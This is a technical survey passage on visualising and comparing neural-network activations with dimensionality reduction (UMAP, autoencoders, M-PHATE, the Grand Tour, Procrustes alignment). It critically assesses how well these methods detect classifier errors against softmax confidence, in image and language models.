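Survey telescopes find exploding stars and other short-lived events by subtracting an old image of the sky from a new one. Most of the spots that remain are "bogus", caused by noise or imperfect subtraction. In *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) trained a convolutional network to filter out these spots without human labels. They inserted artificial supernovae into the images as examples of real events. For bogus examples, they used everything the survey itself had detected, although some of it was real.

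One study applied UMAP to the last hidden layer's activations in a network that classifies detections as real or bogus, and built an interactive plot in which users can colour the points by type of error, signal strength or the network's uncertainty. Real and bogus detections separated broadly, and most errors lay near the boundary between them. The bogus class contained regions with different causes, which the training labels had not distinguished. One region held pairs of bright and dark spots, which arise when the two images being subtracted are slightly misaligned, and another held mainly dark spots from excessive subtraction.

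Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues used the plot to inspect errors and possible wrong labels. They call it a qualitative complement to their measurements and report no change to the network because of it. They support the filter with other evidence, such as its correct classification of 304 of 306 objects that they had checked by hand. The plot also raised a question for later research. Weak and strong signals were mixed together, particularly in the bogus region, so the network probably relies on image features that signal strength does not capture well.

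The researchers placed the example images around the published plot by hand, and their positions are approximate. They tried 20 combinations of UMAP settings and chose one by how widely it spread the points. This criterion avoids a collapsed plot, but it does not test whether the regions persist under other settings. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues say it does not measure the quality of the representation.

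Other recent studies handle the settings differently. *LUNCH* (2025), which presents a classifier for short-lived high-energy events in the sky, varied the number of neighbours from 2 to 50 and the minimum distance from 0.01 to 0.99 to check that the plot was stable. *Spectral Considerations on Unsupervised Time-domain EEG Representation Learning with Deep Networks* (2026) used 100 neighbours throughout and otherwise kept the defaults. It coloured recordings of brain activity by diagnosis and by the strength of different brain rhythms, as a "qualitative and intuitive" way to evaluate training. Fixed settings make a study's plots easier to compare, but only varying the settings can show whether a pattern depends on them.

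### Successes without a failure rate

These demonstrations give good reason to look at embeddings and test the patterns that appear in them. They cannot show how often embeddings mislead, because none of the researchers reported how many patterns they followed up in vain. Carter and colleagues say that they picked some of their examples and that not every comparison of classes yields an effective patch. Rauber and colleagues found no case in which an embedding failed to give useful feedback, but they tested only one of their leads by retraining. Measuring an error rate would require models whose faults are known in advance and a record of false alarms as well as discoveries.

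## Self-introspection: an autoencoder trained on a classifier's activations

With most embeddings of activations, a person has to judge the plot by eye. Pardo, Gutiérrez-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2019), in *Coloring the Black Box*, compressed a classifier's activations to a point in a plane and also trained another network to predict, from the point's position, how wrong the classifier's answer was. They called the method "self-introspection" and argued that unsupervised dimensionality reduction should be an essential part of evaluating and designing models.

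They chose an autoencoder because, with its explicit encoder, an error estimate can accompany every new answer.

### A classifier, an autoencoder and an error estimator

The classifier turns an image $x$ into ten outputs $\hat y$, one per class. The researchers joined the activations of its hidden layers into one long activation vector $h$, so that each image has a single point for the whole network instead of one point per layer. An autoencoder compresses $h$ to two numbers, $z$, and reconstructs it as $\hat h$. The estimator receives only $z$ and predicts the classifier's error:

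$$x \to h \to \hat y, \qquad h \to z \to \hat h, \qquad z \to \hat e$$

The error is $e = \tfrac12\|y-\hat y\|^2$, where $\hat y$ is the classifier's output and $y$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the classifier gives 0.9 to the correct class and 0 to the rest, the error is 0.005. If it gives 1 to a wrong class and 0 to the rest, the error is 1. Because errors differ by several orders of magnitude, the estimator predicts their base-10 logarithm, which is −2.3 in the first case and 0 in the second. Pardo and colleagues proposed the negative of this estimate as a measure of confidence.

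They built the system for two classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for small colour photographs.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 12 dense (fully connected) layers of 200 units | Convolutional layers, then 3 dense layers of 512 units |
| Activations encoded | All 2,400 | 1,536, from the dense layers only |
| Test accuracy | 96.57% | 76.2% |
| Errors in 10,000 test images | 343 | 2,380 |

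The autoencoder has three layers of 200 units on each side of the bottleneck, and the estimator has three layers of the same size. For the photographs, the embedding excludes the convolutional layers, which do most of the image processing. The researchers left those layers for future work.

A drawback of joining the layers is that those with larger activations have more influence on the embedding, because the reconstruction error is a sum of squares. If one layer's activations vary ten times as much as another's, the same relative error in the first layer adds a hundred times as much to the sum. Pardo and colleagues do not report rescaling the layers.

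### Gradient stops

A training algorithm computes how a small change in each of a network's weights would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights accordingly. It computes these rates of change, called gradients, backwards from the loss towards the input. In a chain of networks, the gradients of one network's loss would normally continue into the network before it, but Pardo and colleagues blocked them at three places.

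- **Between the hidden layers and the autoencoder.** Without this block, training would change the classifier to make its activations easier to compress.
- **Between the bottleneck and the estimator.** Without it, training would rearrange the embedding to make errors easier to predict. The errors depend on the labels, so the embedding would no longer be unsupervised.
- **Between the classifier's output and the error.** Without it, training could change the classifier's answers to make its errors more predictable.

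The activations still pass forward through all three networks. The networks can therefore train at the same time, or one after another in the order classifier, autoencoder, estimator. In either case, the autoencoder and the estimator do not affect the classifier they are meant to examine.

### The Gaussian penalty

A plain autoencoder can scatter its two-number codes anywhere in the plane. A variational autoencoder has an additional penalty that pushes the codes towards a chosen distribution, usually a Gaussian, which in two dimensions is a round cloud that thins out from the centre. Pardo and colleagues used a variant called InfoVAE. Its penalty is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the codes $z$ and points $u$ drawn at random from a standard Gaussian:

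$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(z,z')} + \overline{k(u,u')} - 2\,\overline{k(z,u)}$$

Here $k$ measures similarity, which decreases with distance, and a bar means the average over pairs. If the codes all lie in one small region, they are much more similar to one another than to the Gaussian points, so the penalty is large. The penalty is zero when the two distributions match.

The penalty keeps the embedding compact, which simplifies later calculations. If the codes match the target distribution perfectly, 95 per cent of them lie within 2.45 units of the centre. But the penalty also forces the ten classes to share one round cloud without large gaps, so the width of the gap between two classes is poor evidence of how different their activations are.

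### Paths during training, and errors between clusters

Pardo and colleagues recorded the digit classifier's activations throughout training, then trained a single autoencoder on all of them. They drew each image as a line that faded from grey to the colour of its class. The lines moved apart as training went on, some much further than others. The researchers suggest that the images whose lines moved least are the ones that are hard for the classifier to separate.

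The researchers trained new autoencoders for the finished classifiers. Images of the same class formed clusters, and the misclassified digits mostly lay in the border areas between them. When they coloured the plane by estimated error, the high values fell in these same areas for both training and test images. One classifier had labelled a 4 as a 2. The image produced weak activations, and its point lay between the clusters for 4 and 2. A 6 had been labelled as a 4, possibly because of its small loop. This image activated units associated with both digits, and its point lay about halfway between their clusters.

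Pardo and colleagues conclude that errors result from uncommon activations. The plots fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, which is that the border areas may mostly contain images with near-ties between two outputs. The classifier computes its outputs from the last hidden layer, which is part of $h$, so if an image's activations are partly typical of a 6 and partly of a 4, both outputs are likely to be fairly high. Anyone could find these near-ties by looking at the ten outputs.

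### Sorting the units

Training starts from random weights, so the position of a unit within its layer has no meaning. To put the units in a meaningful order, Pardo and colleagues estimated each unit's expected activation for every digit and assigned the unit to the digit with the highest value. They argued that computing these expected values directly would mean integrating over thousands of dimensions. Instead, they found the average code of each class in the plane and passed it through the decoder $g$:

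$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid k] \approx g\big(\mathbb{E}[z \mid k]\big)$$

Decoding a class's average code is unnecessary, because averaging the class's recorded activation vectors estimates the same quantity in one pass over the data. It can also give a wrong answer, since the decoder is not linear. Suppose a unit's activation equals $z^2$, where $z$ is the code, and a class has two groups of images, at $z=-1$ and $z=1$. The unit's average activation is 1, but the average code is 0, and the decoder returns 0. This error can occur when a class splits into two clusters, as the house numbers did for Rauber and colleagues.

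After sorting, every digit had a bright band of active units running through the 12 layers, with roughly the same number of units for each digit. Other units were inhibited or close to zero, and a scattered group was weakly active for all ten digits. Pardo and colleagues took the bands as evidence of a structure that the random starting weights had obscured.

The sorting would produce bands even if the network had learned nothing. If a unit's ten expected activations were random draws from a bell curve, the highest would average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Grouping units by the digit with the highest value would then give each digit a block of bright units. The bands also narrow towards the output, which this effect alone does not explain. Sorting the units of an untrained network in the same way would show how much of the pattern comes from training. The evidence is only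 correlational, as it is for Rauber and colleagues' maps of units.

### Noisy and adversarial images

The explicit encoder let Pardo and colleagues follow one image as it changed. They made 200 copies of a handwritten 1 and added different random noise to each. With more noise, the copies' points moved away from the clean image's position, and even modest noise moved some towards the 2s and 4s. When they trained the same architecture on noisy images and repeated the test, the points stayed much closer to the clean image's position.

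This agrees with what was already known about training on noise. But the two classifiers have different activation spaces and embeddings, so the lengths of the displacements are not directly comparable. It is fair to compare whether the points leave the cluster of 1s, but this only shows whether each classifier still recognises the digit, which its accuracy on the noisy copies would also show. The embedding adds the direction of the drift, here for a single image.

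Pardo and colleagues also used adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a classifier give a particular wrong answer. They gradually altered six photographs from the CIFAR-10 test set towards each of the ten classes and plotted the path of each photograph's activations. When an alteration succeeded, the path led from the correct cluster to the target cluster. Several paths partly overlapped, and some alterations failed. The classifier came to label a white car as a ship, plane or truck, but not as a bird, deer, dog or horse.

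Many paths crossed areas with a high estimated error, so the researchers suggested detecting attacks at these crossings. However, an attacker would normally submit only the finished image, and the estimator will rate that image as safe if its point already lies well inside the target cluster. The researchers also suggested protecting the autoencoder by keeping its weights secret, so that an attacker could not compute its gradients, but they tested neither idea.

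### How well the estimates identified errors

Pardo and colleagues tested the estimator by comparing its error estimates for correctly classified and misclassified test images within each class. On MNIST, the estimates for misclassified images were on average two to three orders of magnitude higher. On CIFAR-10, the two groups overlapped much more. Many cat images lay inside the dog cluster and vice versa, and the estimator gave some of these images the same low values as correctly classified ones.

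This is because the estimator can only learn what is typical of a location. Suppose 90 per cent of the training images at some point in the dog cluster are dogs with an error of 0.0001, and 10 per cent are cats with an error of 1. The base-10 logarithms of these errors are −4 and 0, so the prediction with the lowest squared error is their weighted average, −3.6, or an error of about 0.00025. This is 4,000 times too low for the cats. It is also far below the average error at that location, which is about 0.1, so predicting logarithms makes a mixed area look much safer than it is.

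Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses errors of this kind. They see the CIFAR-10 results as encouraging because the estimated errors were higher for classes on which the classifier was less accurate, such as cats, birds and dogs. A table of accuracy by class would also identify those classes. The estimator also learned from the classifier's errors on the images used to train the classifier, which are a good guide to later errors only if the classifier has not overfitted.

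The paper does not report how many errors the estimates would catch at a given rate of false alarms. The usual summary of this trade-off is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without such a figure, the estimator is hard to compare with other methods.

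### The missing comparison with output confidence

The obvious alternative is the classifier's own confidence. Most classifiers convert their outputs to probabilities with a function called softmax, and the highest probability is the softmax confidence. It needs no autoencoder or estimator, but Pardo and colleagues did not compare their estimates with it.

Chen, Navrátil and colleagues (2018) had already made this comparison on the same photographs in *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes*. They trained a small linear classifier on each layer of a network and fed their outputs to a second model, which predicted whether the network's answer was correct. They set aside 10,000 images for this second model so that it did not learn from errors on images used to train the network. Their work also contradicts Pardo and colleagues' suggestion that nobody had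 yet used one network to study another.

| Score for each CIFAR-10 answer | AUROC, clean labels | AUROC, 30% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Model trained on the outputs | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Model trained on all layers | 0.91 | 0.88 |

Access to the hidden layers helped a great deal when the training data contained wrong labels, but added nothing when the labels were clean. Only part of the gain came from having a trained model at all. Hidden activations can therefore contain information about errors that is missing from the outputs, but an evaluator has to show this for each classifier.

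Larger comparisons suggested that softmax confidence was harder to beat. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues tested many ways of scoring confidence on images that differed from the training data in several respects, including corruption and unfamiliar classes. Plain softmax confidence was the best overall. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) reports that none of the more advanced scores it compared beat softmax consistently across medical data sets.

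### Unusual activations in familiar places

Pardo and colleagues also proposed using the embedding to detect anomalies, assuming that uncommon activations land far from common ones. The reconstruction error and the Gaussian penalty don't guarantee this, because both apply only to the activation vectors used in training. An encoder that reduces 2,400 numbers to two must also map many different vectors to the same point.

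The PCA example with two units shows how this happens. PCA kept one axis, and an input with activations $(2,1)$ landed at 0.67 on it. An input with activations $(12,21)$ also lands at 0.67, although it is far from all the others, because it differs from $(2,1)$ only in the direction perpendicular to the axis. The reconstruction error does reveal the difference, since it is 0.9 for the first input and 23.3 for the second. An autoencoder's reconstruction error provides the same kind of check, but Pardo and colleagues' estimator receives only the position in the plane.

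The activations themselves may also not show that an input is unusual. A classifier can discard information it doesn't need to tell its classes apart, so an unfamiliar input can have the same activations as a familiar one. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) describes this problem, called feature collapse, and *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) concludes that it makes detecting unusual inputs from high-level representations impossible. This is true when the collapse is complete, because no embedding can separate identical vectors.

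*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) reports experiments in which some features irrelevant to the classification collapsed completely, even though the classifier's training included a reconstruction loss. In Pardo and colleagues' system, the gradient stop keeps the reconstruction loss from reaching the classifier, so it cannot preserve anything that the classifier discards.

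### A trial on images of breast tissue

The group soon applied the method to the problem of checking whether surgeons had removed a whole tumour, in *Automated surgical margin assessment in breast conserving surgery using SFDI* (Pardo, Gutiérrez-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2020). They trained four convolutional networks, each on image patches of a different size, to recognise tissue types in images of 70 specimens. They tested each network on specimens left out of its training. An autoencoder again reduced the dense layers' activations to two numbers.

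This time they replaced the error estimator with an estimate of how densely the training images of each tissue type lie around a point. If $p(z \mid k)$ is that density for type $k$, the confidence in $k$ is

$$c_k(z) = \frac{p(z \mid k)}{\sum_j p(z \mid j)}$$

They multiplied each output of the classifier by this confidence, intending to suppress answers that came with unfamiliar activations. But the formula only compares the densities of the different types at a given point, so the confidence can be high even where all the densities are tiny. If the density is $10^{-6}$ for one type and $10^{-9}$ for another, the confidence in the first is 99.9 per cent, although hardly any training image had similar activations.

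The networks' overall accuracy was about 80 per cent, and Pardo and colleagues report that the weighting raised it by about 1 per cent or less. Their results for individual tissue types are mixed. All four networks became slightly less accurate at separating connective tissue from the rest with the weighting. For the network with the largest patches, accuracy fell from 88.0 to 86.1 per cent. The researchers concede that the method cannot detect an error if its activations land where another tissue type is common, a weakness they had also found with cats and dogs.

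### Newer evidence on images

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, October 2026) helps explain why a position in an embedding adds so little to output confidence. It compares 19 existing scores for detecting errors on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The test sets include corrupted versions of the photographs, deliberately difficult photographs, and drawings and other renditions of the same classes. The table gives the mean AUROC across 77 such test sets for three networks.

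| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Agreement with neighbours in activation space (TrustScore) | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| Distance to class centres (Mahalanobis) | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Softmax combined with Shin and Kim's score | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

On their own, the activation-based scores were worse than softmax, and for one network the distance to class centres did worse than chance. Shin and Kim found that these scores mostly measure how clearly an image belongs to one class, which softmax confidence already reflects. Combining them with softmax therefore adds little.

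They looked for the remaining information in the part of activation space that PCA would normally discard. For most networks, they removed the 512 directions of greatest variance from the last hidden layer's activations. In what remained, they measured how far an image lay from correctly classified training images of the predicted class. Combining this distance with softmax did at least as well as softmax alone in 382 of 385 comparisons on their main measure. The gains were largest for networks whose softmax confidence was least reliable, which matches the pattern Chen and colleagues found with noisy labels.

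A two-dimensional bottleneck therefore probably makes an autoencoder worse at flagging individual errors. With only two dimensions, it will encode the largest patterns in the activations, which in a trained classifier are mostly the differences between classes. Softmax already captures those differences, and the bottleneck discards the useful remainder. This evidence is indirect because Shin and Kim worked with hundreds of dimensions, though they found that defining the remainder with an autoencoder or a variational autoencoder instead of PCA made almost no difference. Even with hundreds of dimensions, their score misses images whose activations are typical of the wrong class.

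*Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan, 2026) reports a more dramatic result, which should be treated with caution. A detector trained on activations from five places in a CIFAR-10 classifier had a reported mean AUROC of 0.79, against 0.505 for softmax, but its three runs varied widely, at 0.909, 0.500 and 0.962. The softmax figure is also hard to reconcile with the 0.91 that Chen and colleagues obtained on the same dataset with a similar type of network, so the reported advantage may come from an unusually weak baseline.

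### Newer evidence on language models

Researchers now ask the same question about language models when predicting whether an answer is wrong. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) first built a strong predictor from the question, the text of the answer, the probabilities of the generated words and the agreement between repeated answers. They then added hidden activations from a layer 70 per cent of the way through the model.

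One task was to name entries in databases of cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses, where an invented entry counted as an error. Adding the activations raised the AUROC for detecting errors by 0.002 for one model and 0.004 for the other. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, the gains were 0.029 and 0.060. The activations alone detected errors better on the first task than on the second, so they can score highly by themselves and still have almost no practical benefit. For one of the models, knowing which entry it had named was already enough for an AUROC of 0.983.

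Such scores may also reflect the difficulty of the question. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a linear model can predict from the activations at the end of a prompt whether the code that follows will pass its tests. Prompt length alone also predicts this better than chance, so the paper includes an analysis with the linear effect of length removed from every activation. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), activations alone reached an AUROC of 0.683, and a baseline of word probabilities and question features reached 0.681. Adding the activations to that baseline raised its AUROC by about 0.05.

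These gains are real, but they come from predictors trained on known errors that can use many more than two numbers. A fair test of self-introspection would be to train the same estimator on the classifier's outputs, the two-number code, the full activation vector and combinations of these, then compare the AUROC on new images.

### Grouping errors instead of flagging them

Two dimensions have worked better for a different task, finding groups of similar images on which a classifier does badly. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) developed PlaneSpot for this purpose in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. PlaneSpot reduces the last hidden layer's activations for all images of one class to two dimensions with scvis, which combines the objective of t-SNE with an autoencoder. It then adds the classifier's confidence in the correct class as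 a third coordinate, clusters the points and ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors.

Plumb and colleagues found that PlaneSpot was competitive with, and often better than, existing methods, including some that use many more dimensions. They chose two dimensions partly because clustering is usually easier in few dimensions and partly because people can look at the result. The embedding only has to keep similar images together, since the confidence coordinate and the labels identify which groups contain the errors.

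## Comparing networks during training and across architectures

Self-introspection and PlaneSpot examine one finished classifier, but a designer often has several candidates to choose from, or several saved stages of one training run. The survey *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) describes DeepEyes, a program designers can use during training to judge whether a layer is a suitable size and whether the network needs more or fewer layers. Comparing networks by their embeddings is harder than examining a single network, because embeddings made separately do not share axes.

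### Why separate embeddings do not match

The t-SNE objective depends only on the distances between points in the picture, so rotating or mirroring the picture leaves the objective unchanged. Clusters that lie far apart can also swap places with little effect on the objective. The same holds for UMAP, and *Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour* (Li and Scheidegger, 2021) notes that UMAP embeddings of two layers are therefore unaligned by default.

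In *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*, Li, Zhao and Scheidegger (2020) trained a small classifier of handwritten digits for 99 epochs (passes through the training data). The network began to stabilise at epoch 30, but t-SNE and UMAP each produced quite different pictures for epochs 30, 31 and 32, and their pictures kept changing until the end of training. Most of the change a viewer would see between those pictures came from the reduction method.

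PCA makes no random choices, but its axes are directions in one network's activation space. Unit 17 of one network has no particular relation to unit 17 of another, even if the two differ only in their random seeds, and two architectures may have different numbers of units. Rauber, Fadel and colleagues embedded all the activation vectors from six snapshots of one layer together, but this works only if every vector comes from the same layer. Different networks can still be given the same inputs, and most of the solutions rely on this.

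### M-PHATE: following units through training

*Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks* (Gigante et al., 2019) maps units instead of inputs. In its method, Multislice PHATE (M-PHATE), each point is one unit at one epoch, and its coordinates before reduction are the unit's activations on a fixed sample of inputs. Units from different layers and epochs are comparable because each has one activation per input.

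The method first standardises each unit at each epoch, subtracting its mean activation over the inputs and dividing by the standard deviation. Without this step the units' constants, which shift all of a unit's activations by the same amount, would account for most of the variation. Let $T(\tau,i)$ be the standardised activations of unit $i$ at epoch $\tau$. M-PHATE links two points with the weight

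$$K\big((\tau,i),(\upsilon,j)\big)=\begin{cases}\exp\!\big(-\|T(\tau,i)-T(\tau,j)\|^{\alpha}/\sigma_{\tau,i}^{\alpha}\big) & \text{same epoch } (\tau=\upsilon)\\[2pt] \exp\!\big(-\|T(\tau,i)-T(\upsilon,i)\|^2/\epsilon^2\big) & \text{same unit } (i=j)\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The width $\sigma_{\tau,i}$ is the distance from the unit to its $k$th nearest neighbour in that epoch, so it adapts to each unit. The width $\epsilon$ is the same for all units and epochs, so a unit that changes a lot between two epochs has only a weak link between them. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how sharply the weights fall off with distance.

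M-PHATE then makes the weights symmetric and turns them into the probabilities of a random walk. Each step leads either to a similar unit in the same epoch or to the same unit in another epoch. PHATE embeds the points according to where walks starting from them lead. Two different units at different epochs have no direct link, but they can be close together in the embedding if many short walks connect them.

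Gigante and colleagues first applied M-PHATE to a digit classifier with three layers of 64 units, trained for 300 epochs. The embedding arranged the epochs in order, with large steps early in training and small ones as it settled, and units that responded to the same digit gradually moved closer together. The table compares M-PHATE with other methods on this network. The middle columns give the share of a point's ten nearest neighbours that the embedding kept, first among other units at the same epoch and then among the same unit at other epochs. The last column gives the correlation between how fast the units moved and how fast the validation loss (the loss on images held out of training) changed.

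| Method | Neighbours kept, same epoch | Neighbours kept, same unit | Correlation with change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-PHATE | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| t-SNE with M-PHATE's links | 0.13 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary PHATE | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Ordinary t-SNE | 0.06 | 0.96 | −0.04 |

The special links clearly help, but even M-PHATE lost about three-quarters of a unit's nearest neighbours from the same epoch. Its pictures therefore show a unit's path through training more reliably than they show which units resemble each other at a given moment.

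To study generalisation, Gigante and colleagues trained eight networks with three layers of 128 units. One had no regularisation or randomised data. Four had an L1 or L2 penalty on large weights or large activations, and one used dropout, which switches off random units during training. The last two could only memorise, because one had random labels and the other random pixels. For each network, they summed the variance of the points within each epoch and compared it with the "memorisation error", the gap between training and validation loss. Networks whose units spread out more in the picture had smaller gaps, with a rank correlation of −0.98 across the networks. The total variance was 382 for the dropout network and 0.03 for the random-pixel network.

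Variance does not change when a picture rotates, so this comparison avoids the problem of unrelated axes, though it still depends on each picture's scale. The result also held when M-PHATE was given only training images, with a correlation of −0.95. This is the more useful case, because a designer who has validation images can compute the gap directly. However, the comparison covered only eight networks, and two of them were trained on data from which nothing could generalise. Gigante and colleagues suggest that dropout makes units diverge because they no longer all receive the same training signal, and that this reduces the network's reliance on small differences between images. They did not test this explanation, for example by varying the dropout rate.

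Gigante and colleagues also studied networks that learn five tasks in succession, each requiring them to tell two digits apart. Such networks tend to forget earlier tasks. The researchers combined three training methods with three set-ups: a separate output layer for each task ("task learning"), one shared two-way output ("domain learning") and one ten-way output ("class learning"). When the task changed, the pictures of some networks reorganised abruptly. To measure this, they grouped the units before and after each change and computed the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if the two groupings are identical and about 0 if they agree only by chance. They report a correlation of −0.94 between this index and the final validation loss.

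That correlation comes almost entirely from class learning, where loss was high and the index low for all three training methods. Among the six averages for task and domain learning, the correlation is only about −0.1. In task learning, Adam had the lowest loss of the three training methods, 0.042, and also the lowest index. A reorganisation in the picture is therefore a poor guide to choosing a training method within a set-up.

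The researchers used M-PHATE's visualizations to explain why some penalties and training methods did better than others. They had chosen these penalties and methods beforehand, and M-PHATE did not lead to any new design here.

### The Grand Tour: rotating a linear projection

Li, Zhao and Scheidegger argue against using t-SNE and UMAP to follow training at all. They prefer the Grand Tour, a technique from 1985 that slowly rotates the points in the high-dimensional space and shows a two-dimensional projection of them as an animation. If $x_i$ is an input's activation on unit $i$, and $v_i$ is the place in the picture to which the axis of unit $i$ currently projects, the input appears at

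$$y=\sum_i x_i v_i$$

A point's position thus depends only on its own activations and the current view, so if one input's activations change while the view is fixed, only that input's point moves. The point cannot move further in the picture than it did in activation space, because a projection never lengthens a distance. However, a projection can hide movement, so the view has to rotate.

The argument rests on what Li, Zhao and Scheidegger call data-visual correspondence, the principle that the size of a change in the picture should reflect the size of the change in the data. Their digit classifier began to recognise 1s at epoch 14 and 7s at epoch 21. Between epochs 13 and 14 the outputs changed markedly only for the 1s, but every point moved in t-SNE and UMAP because those methods position each point in relation to all the others. Dynamic t-SNE, which discourages movement between successive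 pictures, did not make the change easy to see either. In a fixed linear projection of the ten outputs, the 1s and later the 7s visibly moved to their own corners.

The final layer suits this method particularly well. Its ten outputs are probabilities that add up to 1, so each point is a weighted average of ten corners, one per class. An input whose probability is split equally between two classes appears halfway between their corners. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, the researchers dragged the corners for sandals, trainers and ankle boots into a triangle. Most of the uncertain images lay along its edges, so the network usually confused only two of the three classes at a time. Pullovers, coats and shirts filled the inside of their triangle, which means the network confused all three at once. t-SNE drew the three kinds of shoe as separate clusters. UMAP grouped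 them, but its picture did not distinguish a three-way confusion from several two-way ones.

Hidden layers need an extra step, because a layer's weights usually rotate the activation space as well as stretching it, and a rotation would send every point across the screen for no good reason. Any weight matrix can be written as a rotation, a scaling of the axes and another rotation:

$$A=U\Sigma V^\top$$

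The Grand Tour already goes through the possible rotations, so an extra rotation makes no difference to it. The researchers therefore show each step between layers as a change from $xU$ to $xU\Sigma$, in which the points only stretch or shrink along each axis. Aligning the layers this way let them trace the separation of shoes from other clothing back to the fifth layer.

The loss curve flattened around epochs 14 and 21, and the researchers point out that plotting a separate curve for each class immediately identifies the 1s and 7s as the digits involved. The animation is therefore more useful to a designer who would not think of splitting the loss by class. The researchers do not explain why the network learned these two digits so late, and they did not change the training to test whether learning them earlier would help. The networks were small, and their ten outputs are easy to watch.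 The researchers acknowledge that t-SNE and UMAP make better use of two dimensions for finding clusters, and they suggest combining the approaches.

### UMAP Tour: rotating one embedding onto another

UMAP Tour uses UMAP to reduce each layer's activations to 15 dimensions instead of two, displays the result with the Grand Tour, and rotates one layer's embedding to match another's. For a middle layer of GoogLeNet, a convolutional network for photographs, UMAP's loss fell steeply from two to four dimensions, more slowly up to eight, and hardly at all after that. A two-dimensional embedding therefore loses structure that UMAP can preserve with more dimensions.

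Let $X$ and $Y$ be two embeddings of the same inputs, with one row per input. Finding the best match between them is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem:

$$\min_Q \|XQ-Y\|_F^2 \quad\text{subject to } Q^\top Q=I$$

The matrix $Q$ may rotate or mirror $X$ but not stretch it. To find it, the program decomposes $X^\top Y$ into $U\Sigma V^\top$ and sets $Q=UV^\top$. The same decomposition provides a similarity score,

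$$s(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_*}{\sqrt{\|X^\top X\|_*\,\|Y^\top Y\|_*}}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal of $\Sigma$, called the singular values. If both embeddings have the same overall size, scaled to 1, the squared distance that remains after the best rotation is $2(1-s)$.

Suppose a two-dimensional picture places four inputs at $(2,0)$, $(-2,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, and a second picture shows the same points rotated by a quarter turn. The squared distances between matching points add up to 20, although the pictures contain the same information. After alignment, the distance is 0 and the score is 1. If instead the second picture is not rotated but its second and third inputs are swapped, no rotation can make the pictures match, and the score drops to 0.5.

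Li and Scheidegger checked the score against centred kernel alignment (CKA), an established measure that compares the pairwise similarities of inputs in two layers. They trained four convolutional networks of different depths on small colour photographs, then computed CKA on the original activations and their score on the 15-dimensional embeddings. Across pairs of layers, the two scores had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.96, so the reduction to 15 dimensions kept most of what CKA measures. The correlation does not show that individual points are in the right places, because both scores are totals over thousands of images.

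The experiments on larger networks used 50,000 photographs from ImageNet. The early layers of GoogLeNet arranged the photographs mainly by colour, and a later layer by features such as which way an animal was facing. Photographs of dogs with people were near other photographs of people in one middle layer, but were grouped with other photographs of dogs a few layers later. Photographs of people holding fish were grouped with other photographs of fish only in the second-to-last layer.

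They then aligned a middle layer of GoogLeNet with one of ResNet-50, a newer and deeper network, and got a score of 0.81. Photographs of dogs, food, vehicles, and insects and snakes lay in matching places, but electronics, buildings and clothing formed a cluster in GoogLeNet and were spread out in ResNet-50. A single score does not show such differences. But UMAP may have placed or split the cluster differently in one run, which Procrustes cannot correct because it applies one rotation to the whole embedding. Comparing these photographs' nearest neighbours in the two networks' original activation vectors would check this directly. Li and Scheidegger did not connect the cluster with either network's accuracy or change either network. They propose using such pictures to choose a layer for transfer learning, which means reusing part of an old network for a new task, but they do not report a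 trial.

### Clusters computed before the reduction

Another way to avoid unrelated axes is to compare structure computed in activation space. *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) does this with persistent homology, a branch of topology that tracks how the shape of a set of points changes with scale. It uses only the simplest part of persistent homology. Starting from the activation vectors of 200 images, it links every pair closer than a threshold, then raises the threshold until all the images form one group. The groups merge in the same order as in single-linkage clustering, a much older method, as Athreya and Rosen acknowledge.

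To choose a threshold, they compare the groups $C_k$ with the true classes $T_j$ by two measures:

$$\text{purity}=\frac1N\sum_k\max_j|C_k\cap T_j|,\qquad \text{homogeneity}=\frac1N\sum_j\max_k|C_k\cap T_j|$$

Purity is low if groups mix classes, and homogeneity is low if classes are split across groups. With ten classes, if each of the 200 images is its own group, purity is 1 but homogeneity is 10/200, or 0.05. HOLE uses the threshold with the highest weighted average of the two, so this step needs labels. PCA then positions the points for display, but the group boundaries come from the full activation vectors.

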